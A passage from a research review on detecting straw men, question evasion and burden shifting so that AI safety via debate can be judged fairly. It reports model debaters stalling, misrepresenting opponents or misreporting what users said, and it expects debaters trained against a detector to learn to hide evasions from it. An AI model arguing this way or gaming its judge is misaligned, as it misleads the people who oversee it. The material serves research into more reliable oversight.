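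Papadopulos and colleagues asked four models to write down the logical form of the exchange, match it to a pattern and name the fallacy. Only o4-mini got it right, by recording that the professor had answered an exaggerated version of the proposal. The other three failed in different ways:

- GPT-4.1-mini recorded both versions but treated the objection as a chain of escalating consequences, and called it a hasty generalization.
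- Llama-3.3-70B wrote down only the professor's sentence, which removed the original proposal, and called it a false cause.
- Gemma-3-27b changed "a perfect score" back into "extra points", which removed the exaggeration, and called it a deductive fallacy.

Gemma tidied the professor's words into a coherent argument and so removed the straw man it was supposed to find. This mistake is especially worrying for a system that summarizes debates before checking them. A detector for AI debate should therefore compare the original sentences and keep any summary separate. The example also shows that giving a model both turns isn't enough, although it is a single case and newer models may handle it easily.

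### Transfer to other corpora

A detector for AI debate would have to work on text unlike its training examples. Papadopulos and colleagues tested this by using the patterns from LOGIC on two other corpora. On Reddit comments, o4-mini's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.8% with a list of names to 84.7% with the patterns. On the presidential debates, it fell from 67.3% to 65.5%, though macro-F1 improved from 0.51 to 0.56. Emotional language makes up 62.5% of the debate test set, so a program that always chose that label would be almost as accurate.

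Examples from the debates themselves helped much more, with accuracy reaching 81.7% when the prompt included the most similar labelled example from each class. This suggests that anyone building a detector for AI debate should collect labelled AI debates instead of relying on quizzes. But neither test corpus has a label for straw men or burden shifting, so these experiments don't show whether detection of those moves transfers.

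### False alarms on sound arguments

LOGIC contains no sound arguments, and Jeong and colleagues' prompts state that the text contains one of the listed fallacies. These tests measure how well a model names the fallacy in a text, given that there is one. If the same setup were used on 100 debate replies, 10 of them unfair, it would flag all 100 as fallacious, and 90 of those flags would be wrong.

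MAFALDA is more useful in this respect because 63 of its 200 texts contain no fallacy. People raise false alarms on these texts too. One text says that reasonable gun regulations don't lead to the government keeping lists and coming after all gun owners. Helwe and colleagues consider it free of fallacies, but their four volunteers each labelled it differently, including as false causality and as an appeal to popular opinion. The volunteers knew they were looking for fallacies, and the sentence's length and heated tone may have made them suspicious.

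Helwe and colleagues used a definition of fallacy that covers any argument whose premises don't guarantee its conclusion, and they included it in their prompts along with the list of labels. This definition could cause false alarms, because it covers almost every argument from evidence, including A's argument that the patch is ready because it passed its load test. A debater shouldn't lose for giving good but inconclusive evidence, so a detector for AI debate needs to check for specific rule violations instead.

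"No fallacy" labels are also unreliable. For the Reddit corpus, crowdworkers looked for one type of fallacy at a time and labelled a text "no fallacy" if that type was absent. Helwe and colleagues found other fallacies in some of these texts, so a model that correctly detected one would have been marked wrong.

The *CoCoLoFa* prompt gives the model the article title and the parent comment, and lets it answer "unknown" if it doesn't have enough information. Debate detectors would do well to copy this. A detector that is given "So you're saying the patch can never fail" without A's words should answer "unknown". It could then retrieve A's earlier turns and try again.

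### Fallacies written to order

Since real examples are scarce, researchers have asked language models to write artificial ones. The model-steering study *Beyond Linear Steering* includes 978 debate questions, such as whether schools should abolish standardized tests, and ten styles for answering them. Two of the styles are "Straw Man Reframing" and "Burden of Proof Shift".

These prompts contain no opponent, so to write a straw man, the model has to make up the argument it distorts. This produces what Aikin and Casey call a hollow man. To shift the burden of proof, the model has to respond to a challenge that nobody made. The results can illustrate an unfair debater's style, but there is no actual opponent's position to check them against.

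The researchers also tried to suppress each of the ten styles by altering a small model's internal activity as it wrote, and a language model judged whether the style had gone. With one of their methods, suppressing burden shifting had a success score of 0.68, among the highest, while suppressing straw man had the lowest, 0.10. This may be because burden shifting has more recognizable wording, whereas the judge had no original position to compare with a straw man. But other explanations are possible, and suppressing a style isn't the same task as detecting it.

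Responses may also name the fallacy that the model was asked to produce. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) collected nearly 24,000 responses from four models to requests for whataboutism, personal attacks or red herrings. Two other language models checked whether each response contained a fallacy and whether it named the one requested.

| Model | Responses containing a fallacy | Responses naming the requested fallacy |
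|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.6% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 33.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.9% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.6% | 19.3% |

Claude named the fallacy almost every time it produced one, and GPT-5.5 usually did. The other two named it less than half the time. A classifier trained on such responses could learn to rely on the word "whataboutism", which a debater trying to win wouldn't use. Deleting the word wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the rest of the response may still read like a demonstration written for someone who expects a fallacy.

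Kanke found that models mostly stopped naming the fallacy when the request didn't name one either. This makes the text more realistic, but the researcher no longer knows which label it should have. Even when the request names a fallacy, that name is an unreliable label for the response, because Claude and GPT-5.5 produced a different fallacy about half the time when they complied. People would have to check the responses, so generating them would save much less work. They would also have to collect examples of straw men and burden shifting separately, because *DeflectBench* covers neither.

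A template in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (2025) avoids the missing-opponent problem by stating a group's specific, nuanced position before attributing an extreme or unrelated one to the same group, so a checker can compare the two. But this contrast is probably much easier to spot than a distortion that changes one noun. The template also never attacks the distorted position, as a straw man would, so it produces only a misattribution.

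### Labelling real replies

Online arguments in which people quote what they are answering may be a better source. *Argument Undermining* (2021) draws on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Each of its 111,900 examples contains the original argument, the sentences a critic quoted from it and the critic's reply. The paper uses them to teach models to write counterarguments, so they have no fallacy labels. Annotators could add labels by reading the original argument and marking whether the reply changes the strength or scope of the quoted claim.

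This would produce examples that include both texts and come from critics with a motive to win, though probably with fewer blatant inventions than in ordinary argument, because critics who quote a sentence have just reread it. To keep a classifier from relying on phrases such as "so you're saying", the annotators could pair each reply with two versions of the original claim, one that the reply distorts and one that it restates fairly. A classifier that has learned only the phrases will give both pairs the same answer and get one wrong.

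## Question evasion in presidential interviews

Evasion is easier to label than a straw man because the question usually appears right next to the answer in the record. The best-measured test of evasion detection is CLARITY, a 2026 competition in which research teams built programs to classify how US presidents answered interviewers. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and results. The competition's website, SemEval's *CLARITY*, cites research by Peter Bull in which politicians gave clear responses to 39–46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70–89% for other people.

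### Nine ways to respond

The organisers collected 287 interviews from 2006 to 2023 from the White House website. They released 3,448 question-answer pairs for training and 308 for development, and kept another 237 for the final ranking. Since reporters often ask several things at once, they had ChatGPT split compound questions into single ones. Annotators checked the split and labelled the answer to each part separately. Otherwise, a president who answered one question out of three would get a single label that didn't show which two he had skipped.

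The nine labels fall into three levels of clarity. The table shows invented replies to A's question, "Which faults make the patch unsafe?"

| Clarity | Label | Meaning | B's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | States the requested information | "It corrupts user data and breaks the login page." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Gives the information indirectly | "Ask the testers who lost their files and couldn't log in." |
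| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives only part of it | "One of them corrupts user data." |
| Ambivalent | General | Stays too vague | "It has serious problems." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on topic, then makes a different point | "Faults matter, but the real issue is A's rushed schedule." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | "Thousands of families trust this company." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Refuses to answer | "I won't list them now." |
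| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Says that the speaker doesn't know | "I don't know which ones." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | "What counts as a fault?" |

The labels describe only the answer, as the organisers deliberately left out the speaker's motives. An ambivalent answer isn't always an evasion, because the category includes implicit answers, which do contain the information requested. Ambivalent answers make up 59% of the training data, and dodging alone makes up about a fifth.

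Real answers often fit several labels, but an annotator has to pick one for each question. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Sage and Greco, 2026) includes an exchange in which a reporter asks a president what he requested in talks about Afghanistan and the US troops. He replies, "No, he asked us about Afghanistan," and mentions an offer of help. He adds, "I won't go into detail now," and moves on to Syria and Libya. He never mentions the troops, which looks like dodging. Moving on to other countries looks like deflection, and the offer of help is at most a partial answer.

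A detector also has to process the whole answer, because an opening that looks like a deflection may be a preamble. In an exchange quoted in *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an interviewer asks how something changes Finland's place in the world, and the speaker begins by giving the context of an earlier remark. This opening is a deflection only if he never gets back to Finland.

### Disagreement and the scoring rule

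Three trained, non-expert annotators labelled the same 317 question-answer pairs. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.64 for the three clarity levels and 0.48 for the nine labels. They almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (0.97), but agreed much less on whether an answer was clear or ambivalent (0.65).

The three annotators used the labels differently on the 308 development pairs, according to Sage and Greco's counts. One labelled 106 answers "explicit" and 29 "general", while another labelled 53 "explicit" and 78 "general". All three chose different labels for 33 pairs.

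The organisers count a predicted evasion type as correct if it matches any annotator's label. This is reasonable for answers that really do have several readings, but it makes the task easier. A program would get a perfect score on the 308 development pairs by copying either the annotator who labelled 106 answers explicit or the one who labelled 53 explicit, even though the label counts imply that these two annotators disagree on at least 65 pairs.

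The rule suits a competition better than a debate. Suppose one reader calls B's answer explicit and another calls it general. A program that labels it general is correct under the rule, but B could fairly object to losing a debate over an answer that a careful reader found clear.

It is unclear how much the rule raises the scores. Sage and Greco tested GPT-5.2 without training examples. Its macro-F1 for evasion type averaged 0.36 on the development pairs, where they compared its answers with each annotator's separately, and reached 0.50 in the official ranking. But its clarity score also rose, from 0.63 to 0.74, and the researchers suspect that the two sets of pairs differ, so some of the increase may come from easier questions.

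### The winning systems

The TeleAI team won both parts of the competition, with a macro-F1 of 0.89 for clarity and 0.68 for evasion type. Its system for evasion types first separated the three kinds of clear non-reply from everything else and gave a confidence level for each decision. If confidence in a non-reply label was low, the system classified the answer again, using a prompt with definitions and examples of the labels it was most likely to confuse. A further step sorted the remaining answers into the other six labels.

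Most of the other leading teams also prompted large language models. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim, 2026) took a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B, each prompted with 27 labelled examples. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos, 2026) combined two language models by weighted voting and added a correction step. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, 2026) had Grok-4-Fast reason through directness and topic before choosing a label.

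| System | Clarity (macro-F1) | Evasion type (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| TeleAI | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Tzouvaras and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Organisers' baseline, revised | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Turk and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Tran Tan and Dinh Thien | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Sage and Greco | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The organisers first reported a baseline score of 0.68 on both tasks, which made TeleAI appear to tie with the baseline on evasion type. The revised figures put TeleAI well ahead, but only six teams beat the baseline on clarity and seven on evasion type.

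Thomas and colleagues conclude that the best approach uses the structure of the labels, for example by predicting the evasion type first and deriving the clarity level from it. The evidence for this is mixed. Turk and colleagues raised GPT-5's clarity score on the development pairs from 0.64 to 0.72, mainly by adding descriptions of the evasion types to its prompt. But Sage and Greco found almost no difference between deriving clarity from the evasion type and predicting it directly when they trained a smaller model, and Tran Tan and Dinh Thien's best prompt with grouped labels was not significantly better than one with a plain list. TeleAI's system differed from the others in many ways, so its lead doesn't show whether using the label structure helps.

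### Vague answers that pass as clear

Most of the errors come from confusing clear answers with ambivalent ones. Turk and colleagues report that their three-model vote confused the two levels on 48 of the 308 development pairs. Their scores for each level imply that the vote made about 59 errors in total, and that the 48 were 27 ambivalent answers labelled clear and 21 clear answers labelled ambivalent. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that a much smaller model, trained partly on artificial examples, also confused these two levels most often.

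The individual evasion types are harder still. These are Tran Tan and Dinh Thien's results for their best system on the development pairs, scored against the annotators' majority label:

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claims ignorance | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Declining | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Explicit | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Dodging | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Deflection | 0.22 | 0.52 |
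| General | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Implicit | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Partial | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The system recognizes open refusals easily, although its perfect score for clarification rests on about four examples. Its results on dodging, where an answer ignores the question, are the most troubling for debate. It was usually right when it labelled an answer as dodging, but it missed four out of five such answers. It most often labelled the missed ones implicit, meaning it found an answer where the annotators saw none. It also labelled 42% of implicit answers explicit. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien think the model treats a relevant topic as a sign of a direct answer, and that step-by-step reasoning can lead it to read too much into vague language.

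They suggest a second check on whether the answer stays on the question's main subject and supplies the requested information. Checking the subject would catch the crudest dodges, but B could easily pass by mentioning the patch in every reply. The check would therefore depend mostly on judging whether the answer supplies the requested information, which the model already gets wrong. Newer models would probably do better than Grok-4-Fast, but nobody can reliably measure progress on answers where the annotators disagree.

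### What carries over to debate

The question-and-answer pair also works well as a unit for AI debate, because the transcript contains both the question and the reply, and a detector can compare them without outside sources. Splitting compound questions would also help. If A asks "Which fault makes the patch unsafe, and how often does it occur?" and B replies "About once a week", a detector should record the second question as answered and the first as open. It should also keep A's whole turn, because Turk and colleagues found that showing language models everything the interviewer had said, along with the single question, raised their average clarity score by 4.7 points.

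An answer can look evasive to a reader who doesn't know the subject. For example, if someone is asked whether the Federal Reserve made the right move and replies that Bernanke is doing a great job, they seem to be dodging the question unless the reader knows that Ben Bernanke was the Federal Reserve's chairman. Judges in AI debate will often lack this kind of knowledge, so a debater should have to explain how its reply answers the question.

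The scores may not carry over to AI debate. Thomas and colleagues warn that systems built for these interviews may fail in other settings, such as parliamentary debates. Sage and Greco trained a model on company executives' answers to financial analysts, then on the presidential interviews. Both sets of labels came from the same theories of evasion, but the extra training consistently lowered the model's score on the interviews. The researchers didn't establish whether the subject matter or their training settings caused the drop, so this is only weak evidence against transfer. Debate replies may be easier to classify in one respect, because they are usually shorter than a president's spoken answers.

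### Fair objections and late answers

A debater sometimes has a good reason not to answer. Suppose A asks, "Why did you ignore the load test?" and B replies, "I didn't ignore it. I said that it doesn't test for data corruption." B starts on topic and then makes a different point, which fits the definition of deflection. But if B did discuss the load test earlier, correcting the question is the right response. The president's "No, he asked us about Afghanistan" may also be a fair correction.

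To tell a correction from an evasion, the detector has to check whether B ever accepted the question's premise. Sage and Greco's prompt for GPT-5.2 prevents this check by telling the model to judge from the question and answer alone. That is workable for an interview, but a debate detector needs the earlier turns or a commitment store.

The reply "What counts as load?" would be one of the easiest to label correctly, but the label doesn't show whether B is stalling, as a dishonest debater did in OpenAI's 2019 debates. To determine that, the detector also needs B's next turn.

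CLARITY pairs each question with the answer that immediately follows it, but a debater may answer two turns later or may have answered already. Under Sage and Greco's prompt, "I already answered that" counts as declining if the reply doesn't contain the information. In a debate, this could penalize B for refusing to repeat itself, even though the rules of critical discussion allow B to refuse. A better detector would keep a list of open questions, search the whole transcript for answers to each, and give a final label only when B has no turns left. A dialogue system treats an open challenge the same way, except that the detector also has to judge whether the answer is good enough.

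### Debaters who learn what the detector misses

Unlike the presidents in these interviews, a debater that loses reward for every flagged reply would be trying to fool the classifier. The error analyses suggest that it would learn to give replies that stay on topic and hint at an answer without committing to one. The competition scores therefore probably overstate how well the same systems would detect evasion by debaters trained against them. Measuring the difference would require new human labels for the trained debaters' replies, because the number of flags would fall even if the debaters had only become better at hiding their evasions.

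False alarms are a problem even without such training. On the development pairs, Turk and colleagues' system flagged about 88% of the unclear answers as ambivalent or non-replies, but also 27% of the clear ones. If only 10 of 100 debate replies were unclear, the system would, at the same rates, flag about 9 of them and 24 of the 90 clear replies, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong. It would then be very unfair to make a debater lose after a single flag. A more sensible rule would have the flagged debater answer the question again, with a yes or no if possible, and leave any penalty to a judge who has seen both replies.

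## Detective debates with planted fallacies

A judge must recognize an unfair reply before penalizing it. Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested how well people recognize unfair replies in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026. They planted fallacies in some AI debates and three other manipulations in others: anchoring (treating one opening fact as the reference point for everything later), jargon and extra length. The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side that used them, and few judges could identify that side. The study didn't report a separate result for straw men or test burden shifting.

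### Six turns about a missing necklace

The researchers used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a dinner party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. Judges read the debate but not the story.

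In each debate, each side gave an opening that retold the facts, followed by an argument and a rebuttal. Liu and colleagues produced one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones for every story, 68 in total. Each type of manipulation appeared twice on each side, so it supported the right answer as often as the wrong one. The researchers had a language model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in each manipulated debate, and left the other side's turns unchanged. The final analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and could earn a bonus for choosing correctly.

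### Instructions for a straw man

There were seven kinds of planted fallacy, including the straw man, the hasty generalization and the false dilemma. For a straw man, the instructions tell the model to restate the opponent's position in a simpler, more extreme or less defensible form, then attack that version as if it were the real one. The distortion should sound "plausibly related to the original argument, not obviously fabricated". In one of the two examples, Alex suggests less homework at weekends, and the other speaker responds as if Alex had said students should never study outside class. In the second, a defence lawyer questions a single timestamp, and the prosecutor answers as if the defence had rejected all digital records.

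The paper includes these examples but none of the finished straw men, although the team released the 68 debates separately. A made-up straw man for the necklace story would be "Side A wants you to convict any guest who wore high heels."

Other parts of the prompts made a clear straw man difficult to write. The model wasn't allowed to rebut or invent an opposing claim in its first argument, so a straw man could only appear in the rebuttal. There, the model replied to a fixed summary of the opponent's claim and was told not to let the fallacious style change which claim it was answering, but a straw man has to answer a different claim. The model may have compromised by attacking the real claim in exaggerated language.

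Another model then scored both sides on a rubric that included logic, responsiveness and fair conduct. The researchers regenerated any debate in which either side scored below 27 out of 30. A crude straw man should have failed this check, so the straw men that judges saw were probably either mild or convincing enough that the scoring model missed them.

### The 8.6-point shift

| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
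|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker uses a manipulation | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker uses a manipulation | 149 | 49.7% |

On average, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is half the gap between the last two rows. They helped the right side as often as the wrong one, so they didn't lower overall accuracy. The reported counts imply that judges were correct about 51% of the time with or without manipulation, barely better than chance. The study had no consultancy condition and no judges who went without a debate, so it can't show whether the debates helped.

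The first row of the table complicates the result. Judges chose the first speaker slightly less often when it used a manipulation than when neither side did. Compared with the ordinary debates, the whole average gain therefore comes from manipulations by the second speaker. This could easily be chance, since there were only four ordinary debates, judged by only 72 people in total.

For fallacies alone, the estimated shift was 7.1 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 18.0. None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect by itself. Only 76 people judged debates with fallacies, and a study would need roughly 350 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point shift. If the seven fallacies were equally common, about 11 people saw a straw man.

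The selection of debates probably made the shift among people larger. Six language models judged each manipulated debate and its ordinary version. Liu and colleagues kept the manipulated debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulating side and none switched away. Otherwise, they regenerated it. In the debates they kept, fallacies raised the manipulating side's share of model votes from 50% to 74%, an increase over three times the estimated shift among people. The human result therefore comes from manipulations that had already worked on a model, and a typical fallacy may have less effect.

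This selection also makes the cause of the shift less certain. A rewritten turn can differ from the original in clarity or emphasis as well as reasoning, and the model judges would have favoured a turn just for being better written. The researchers could have ruled this out by rewriting some turns without any manipulation and selecting them in the same way. Better writing might also explain why four very different manipulations had similar estimated effects (7.1 to 11.1 points), although estimates this imprecise could look similar by chance.

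### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed biased arguing, which side seemed more biased, and what kind of bias it was.

| Debate | Reported some bias | Named the right side | Named the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 48.6% | – | – |
| Fallacies | 53.9% | 23.7% | 7.9% |
| All four manipulations | 55.2% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

Nearly half of the judges saw bias in debates where nobody had planted any. If half of all judges report bias whether or not it was planted, and then pick a side at random, 25% will name the right side. Judges did no better than that when fallacies were planted. The comparison is rough, because judges could also answer "both about equally", "neither" or "not sure". Still, a rule that made a debater lose whenever the judge called it more biased might punish fair debaters almost as often as unfair ones.

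The low score for naming the type (7.9%) partly reflects the questionnaire, so it doesn't measure how many people can identify a straw man. All seven fallacies shared the same correct answer, "Uses one selected reasoning shortcut as a recurring reasoning pattern." A judge who had noticed one side distorting the other's claim might well not recognize it from that description.

Judges who correctly identified the manipulative side were less likely to have voted for it (48% against 63%). Recognizing the manipulation may have led them to discount the argument. But they answered the question after voting, and people who reject a case may be more inclined to call it biased. Researchers could separate these explanations by pointing out the manipulation to a random half of the judges before they vote.

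Naming the right side barely changed accuracy (52% versus 51%), which makes sense because the manipulative debater was right half the time.

Judges who said they were familiar with the manipulation they saw were just as likely to side with it as other judges. The most confident judges were right less than half the time. These comparisons are exploratory, but they give little reason to expect choosing confident or experienced judges to solve the problem.

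### Did speaking first help?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the gap, which Liu and colleagues attribute to speaking order, could also reflect differences between the stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the two where it spoke second.

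Some evidence suggests that order did matter. Readers of the original stories, who knew all the facts, found one story in each pair easy and the other difficult. Of the "guilty" votes against the two suspects, the culprit received 84% and 53% in the first pair and 86% and 58% in the second. But a suspect can look more or less guilty in a short debate than in the full story. Swapping the speakers within each story, a check that Kovařík and Carey recommend for any debate protocol, would give a much clearer answer.

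### An opponent who cannot object

Because the researchers left the other side's turns unchanged, no debater responded to a planted fallacy. If the first speaker used a straw man in its rebuttal, the second speaker's reply still came from the ordinary debate. The second speaker's rebuttal ended the debate, so a straw man there got no reply.

This removes the opponent's reply, the part of debate that is supposed to expose unfair arguments. The study mostly measures whether judges catch manipulation without help. Its results are a good reason not to let a debate end on an unanswered rebuttal. They are much weaker evidence about debates in which the honest side can deny making a claim and quote its own words.

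A better test for straw men would use only that fallacy and, in half of the debates, give the misrepresented side an extra turn to object. If the shift were smaller in those debates, the objection would be working. Some debates should also include a false accusation of a straw man, to check that judges aren't just siding with whoever objects last.

Liu and colleagues told the models to use fallacies, so the experiment doesn't show how often debaters would learn to use them. Kenton and colleagues' critic did learn to misrepresent its opponent from reward alone, but its judge was a deliberately weakened model rather than a person.

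### Emotional wording and missed fallacies

A related experiment suggests that people miss more fallacies when the wording is emotional. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 short fallacious arguments from LOGIC, the corpus of teaching examples, and had four language models write 800 emotional versions that were meant to keep the same reasoning. The models added an anecdote or a vivid image, or replaced neutral words with loaded ones. For example, "People who don't like K-pop are racist" became "People who hate K-pop are racist."

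Three crowdworkers read each argument and chose one of five fallacies or "none". They labelled about 91% of the originals as fallacious, but only 86% of the emotional versions. Their macro-F1 for naming the fallacy fell from 0.563 to an average of about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%. Loaded words did the most harm with three of the four models, even though they added the least text. Chen and colleagues suggest that an added sentence leaves the original fallacy intact and visible, while loaded words are mixed into it.

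| | Detective debates | Emotional framing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Six-turn debates | Single short arguments |
| When people looked for faults | After the verdict | While reading, after a practice quiz |
| Examples without a planted fault | Four ordinary debates | None |
| Straw men | Pooled with six other fallacies | None |
| Main result | Verdicts shifted by 8.6 points | Macro-F1 fell by about 0.08 |

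Readers in the second study knew what to look for, and LOGIC has no sound arguments that they could have wrongly flagged. Their much higher detection rate therefore doesn't mean that they were better at spotting fallacies.

Emotional wording made the arguments only slightly more convincing, by 0.04 standard deviations, and readers found most of them unconvincing, with an average rating of 1.67 out of 5. A judge can therefore get worse at identifying a fallacy without becoming much more likely to believe the argument. The link between emotion and fallacy identification is also less simple than the headline result suggests, because readers named fallacies best when they reported enjoyment (0.528) and worst when they reported fear (0.283). These results are correlations too, since readers chose the emotion themselves.

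Chen and colleagues used only arguments that make sense on their own, which excludes most straw men. But their loaded-word edits resemble the small changes that made distortions persuasive in Schumann and colleagues' experiments. A debater who reports an opponent's "don't like" as "hate" changes the strength of the claim as well as its tone.

### Checklists for judges

Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote, but they didn't test this. They write that similar aids have made court judges' decisions more consistent with one another, citing *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007). But that paper's discussion of checklists only proposes that courts use them and doesn't report testing them with judges.

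The evidence in *Blinking on the Bench* comes mainly from medicine. In one study it cites, a computer reminder system for doctors reduced unsafe diagnostic workups from 45.2% to 32.7%. That is encouraging, but a debate judge has to recognize a fault that someone may be trying to hide, whereas a doctor's reminder can list illnesses to consider. *Blinking on the Bench* also warns that judges may apply such lists mechanically or base their decision on only a few of the items.

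The detective debates show how a plausible checklist item could mislead. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. But most of the judges who cited it had judged the necklace story, where the carpet was an important clue. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than the rest (63% against 76%). Across all four stories, they still chose the manipulating side 69% of the time.

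The proposed item about counterarguments might not catch a straw man, because a straw man looks like a reply to one. Questions about the record would be more specific:

| Move | Question to answer before voting |
|---|---|
| Straw man | Which of the opponent's sentences does this attack, and does that sentence claim as much? |
| Evasion | What did the opponent ask, and where is the answer? |
| Burden shifting | What has this side claimed, and what reason has it given? |

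The voting page could require judges to paste in the relevant sentences. This would be a "forcing function", the term *Blinking on the Bench* uses for a design that blocks the next step until the user completes the current one. The detective study already made judges open every turn in order and wait before continuing, so making them read the whole debate is not enough. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, the same Brown University team recommends recording judges' reasons along with the debate and its evidence. Those records would show whether a judge who voted against a straw man had found the distortion.

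A trial of such a checklist should include fair debates as well as manipulated ones. Judges already saw bias in nearly half of the ordinary debates, and a list of faults could make them suspicious of even more. The researchers would need to count both the straw men the checklist helps judges find and the fair paraphrases it leads them to reject.

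## Language models as judges of unfair argument

Checklist questions are practical when the judge is a language model, because it can reread every turn of every debate. Training debaters also takes far more verdicts than people could give, so models would have to supply most of them. A model could identify unfair replies when asked, or give them less weight in its verdict without being asked. Researchers have mostly measured one of these abilities at a time, using models weaker than the best ones publicly available in December 2026.

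### Did the speaker deal with the objection?

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) compares how people and models assess the same 51 debates, on topics such as whether cats are better than dogs. A person debated a model in 38 of them, and two models debated each other in the rest. Five professional annotators and four model judges (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1) identified the arguments in each turn, answered six questions about them and scored each argument from −2 to 2. They also named a winner or called a draw.

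The table shows the highest kappa that any model reached against the annotators' combined labels. The kappa is weighted, so near misses count as partial agreement.

| Question | Best model–human kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the speaker give reasons? | 0.30 |
| Are the reasons consistent? | 0.61 |
| Are the reasons relevant? | 0.61 |
| Do the reasons support the claim? | 0.37 |
| How convincing is the argument? | 0.49 |
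| Does the speaker address counterarguments? | 0.34 |
| How many points does the argument deserve? | 0.48 |
| Who won the debate? | 0.49 |

The question about counterarguments is the closest to a measure of evasion. GPT-4o scored best on it, and Phi-3.5's kappa was zero. The annotators agreed with each other much more, with an average kappa of 0.86 over the first seven questions.

The models did poorly on this question, but it is also an imprecise test for evasion. Its top mark covers both replies that address every counterargument and turns where nobody had raised one. It also doesn't cover whether the speaker addressed the point the opponent actually made. If B misstates A's argument by replying "A says the patch can never fail", one reader might decide that B has addressed the argument and another that B has ignored it.

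Some of the disagreement arose before the judges reached these questions, because the models often found no argument where the annotators saw one. A judge that assesses only what it recognizes as an argument could skip a demand like "Prove it will not fail."

Some people who debated the models complained about unfair tactics. One said the model seemed to be trying to make them believe they had contradicted themselves, which would mean misreporting what they had said. None of the eight questions given to the judges covered this.

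De Wynter and Yuan's main conclusion, which they kept in the version published in July 2026, is that models can't show comprehension of deeper features of a debate, such as argument quality or whether a claim has supporting premises. That seems too sweeping a claim about language models in general, given GPT-4o's moderate agreement on consistency and relevance and the age of the models.

### Draws, scores and winners

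The annotators called 24% of the debates draws, while GPT-4o called 2% draws, o3-mini 4% and the other models none. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) likewise found that models don't fully capture human disagreement on divisive topics. A judge that rarely considers a debate balanced will also rarely let the burden of proof settle it. Otherwise, calling so few draws may do little harm in AI debate, where the judge usually has to pick a side anyway.

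The model judges chose the second player in 62% of debates on average, compared with 37% for the annotators. The second player was always a language model, so the judges may have favoured either text written by models or the second position. Swapping the players' positions would have distinguished between these explanations.

The models also often chose a winner that didn't match the points they had given. This happened in 41% of debates on average, compared with 27% for the annotators. De Wynter and Yuan take this as a sign of inconsistent reasoning. Some of these mismatches may be sensible, though, because adding up points rewards a debater who makes many decent arguments, while in AI debate a single decisive refutation should be enough to win. Consistency is also a weak sign of good judgement, since Phi-3.5 was the most consistent model but its agreement with people was zero on three of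 the questions.

Annotators also disagreed about who won, with a kappa of only 0.41, while GPT-4o reached 0.49 against their majority verdict. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a majority is steadier than any single annotator, but they don't suggest that GPT-4o was worse than a typical annotator at picking winners. It was much worse at telling whether a speaker had dealt with an objection. A model's agreement with people about who won is therefore weak evidence that it can detect unfair argument.

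Unfair argument may be harder for language models to judge in long debates. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked models to rank the arguments in a debate and compared the rankings with a formal method that scores each argument by what attacks and supports it. The rankings matched moderately well, but less well on longer inputs. A judge looking for evasion has to track the same relations to find which objections remain unanswered.

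### Fallacies aimed at a model

In 2024, Payandeh and colleagues had one model try to persuade another with fallacious arguments while a third moderated. The second model often changed its position. But the topics were controversial, such as whether the school day should be longer, so a change of position wasn't necessarily a mistake. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces LoFa, a benchmark built from 1,952 questions with known answers, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust.

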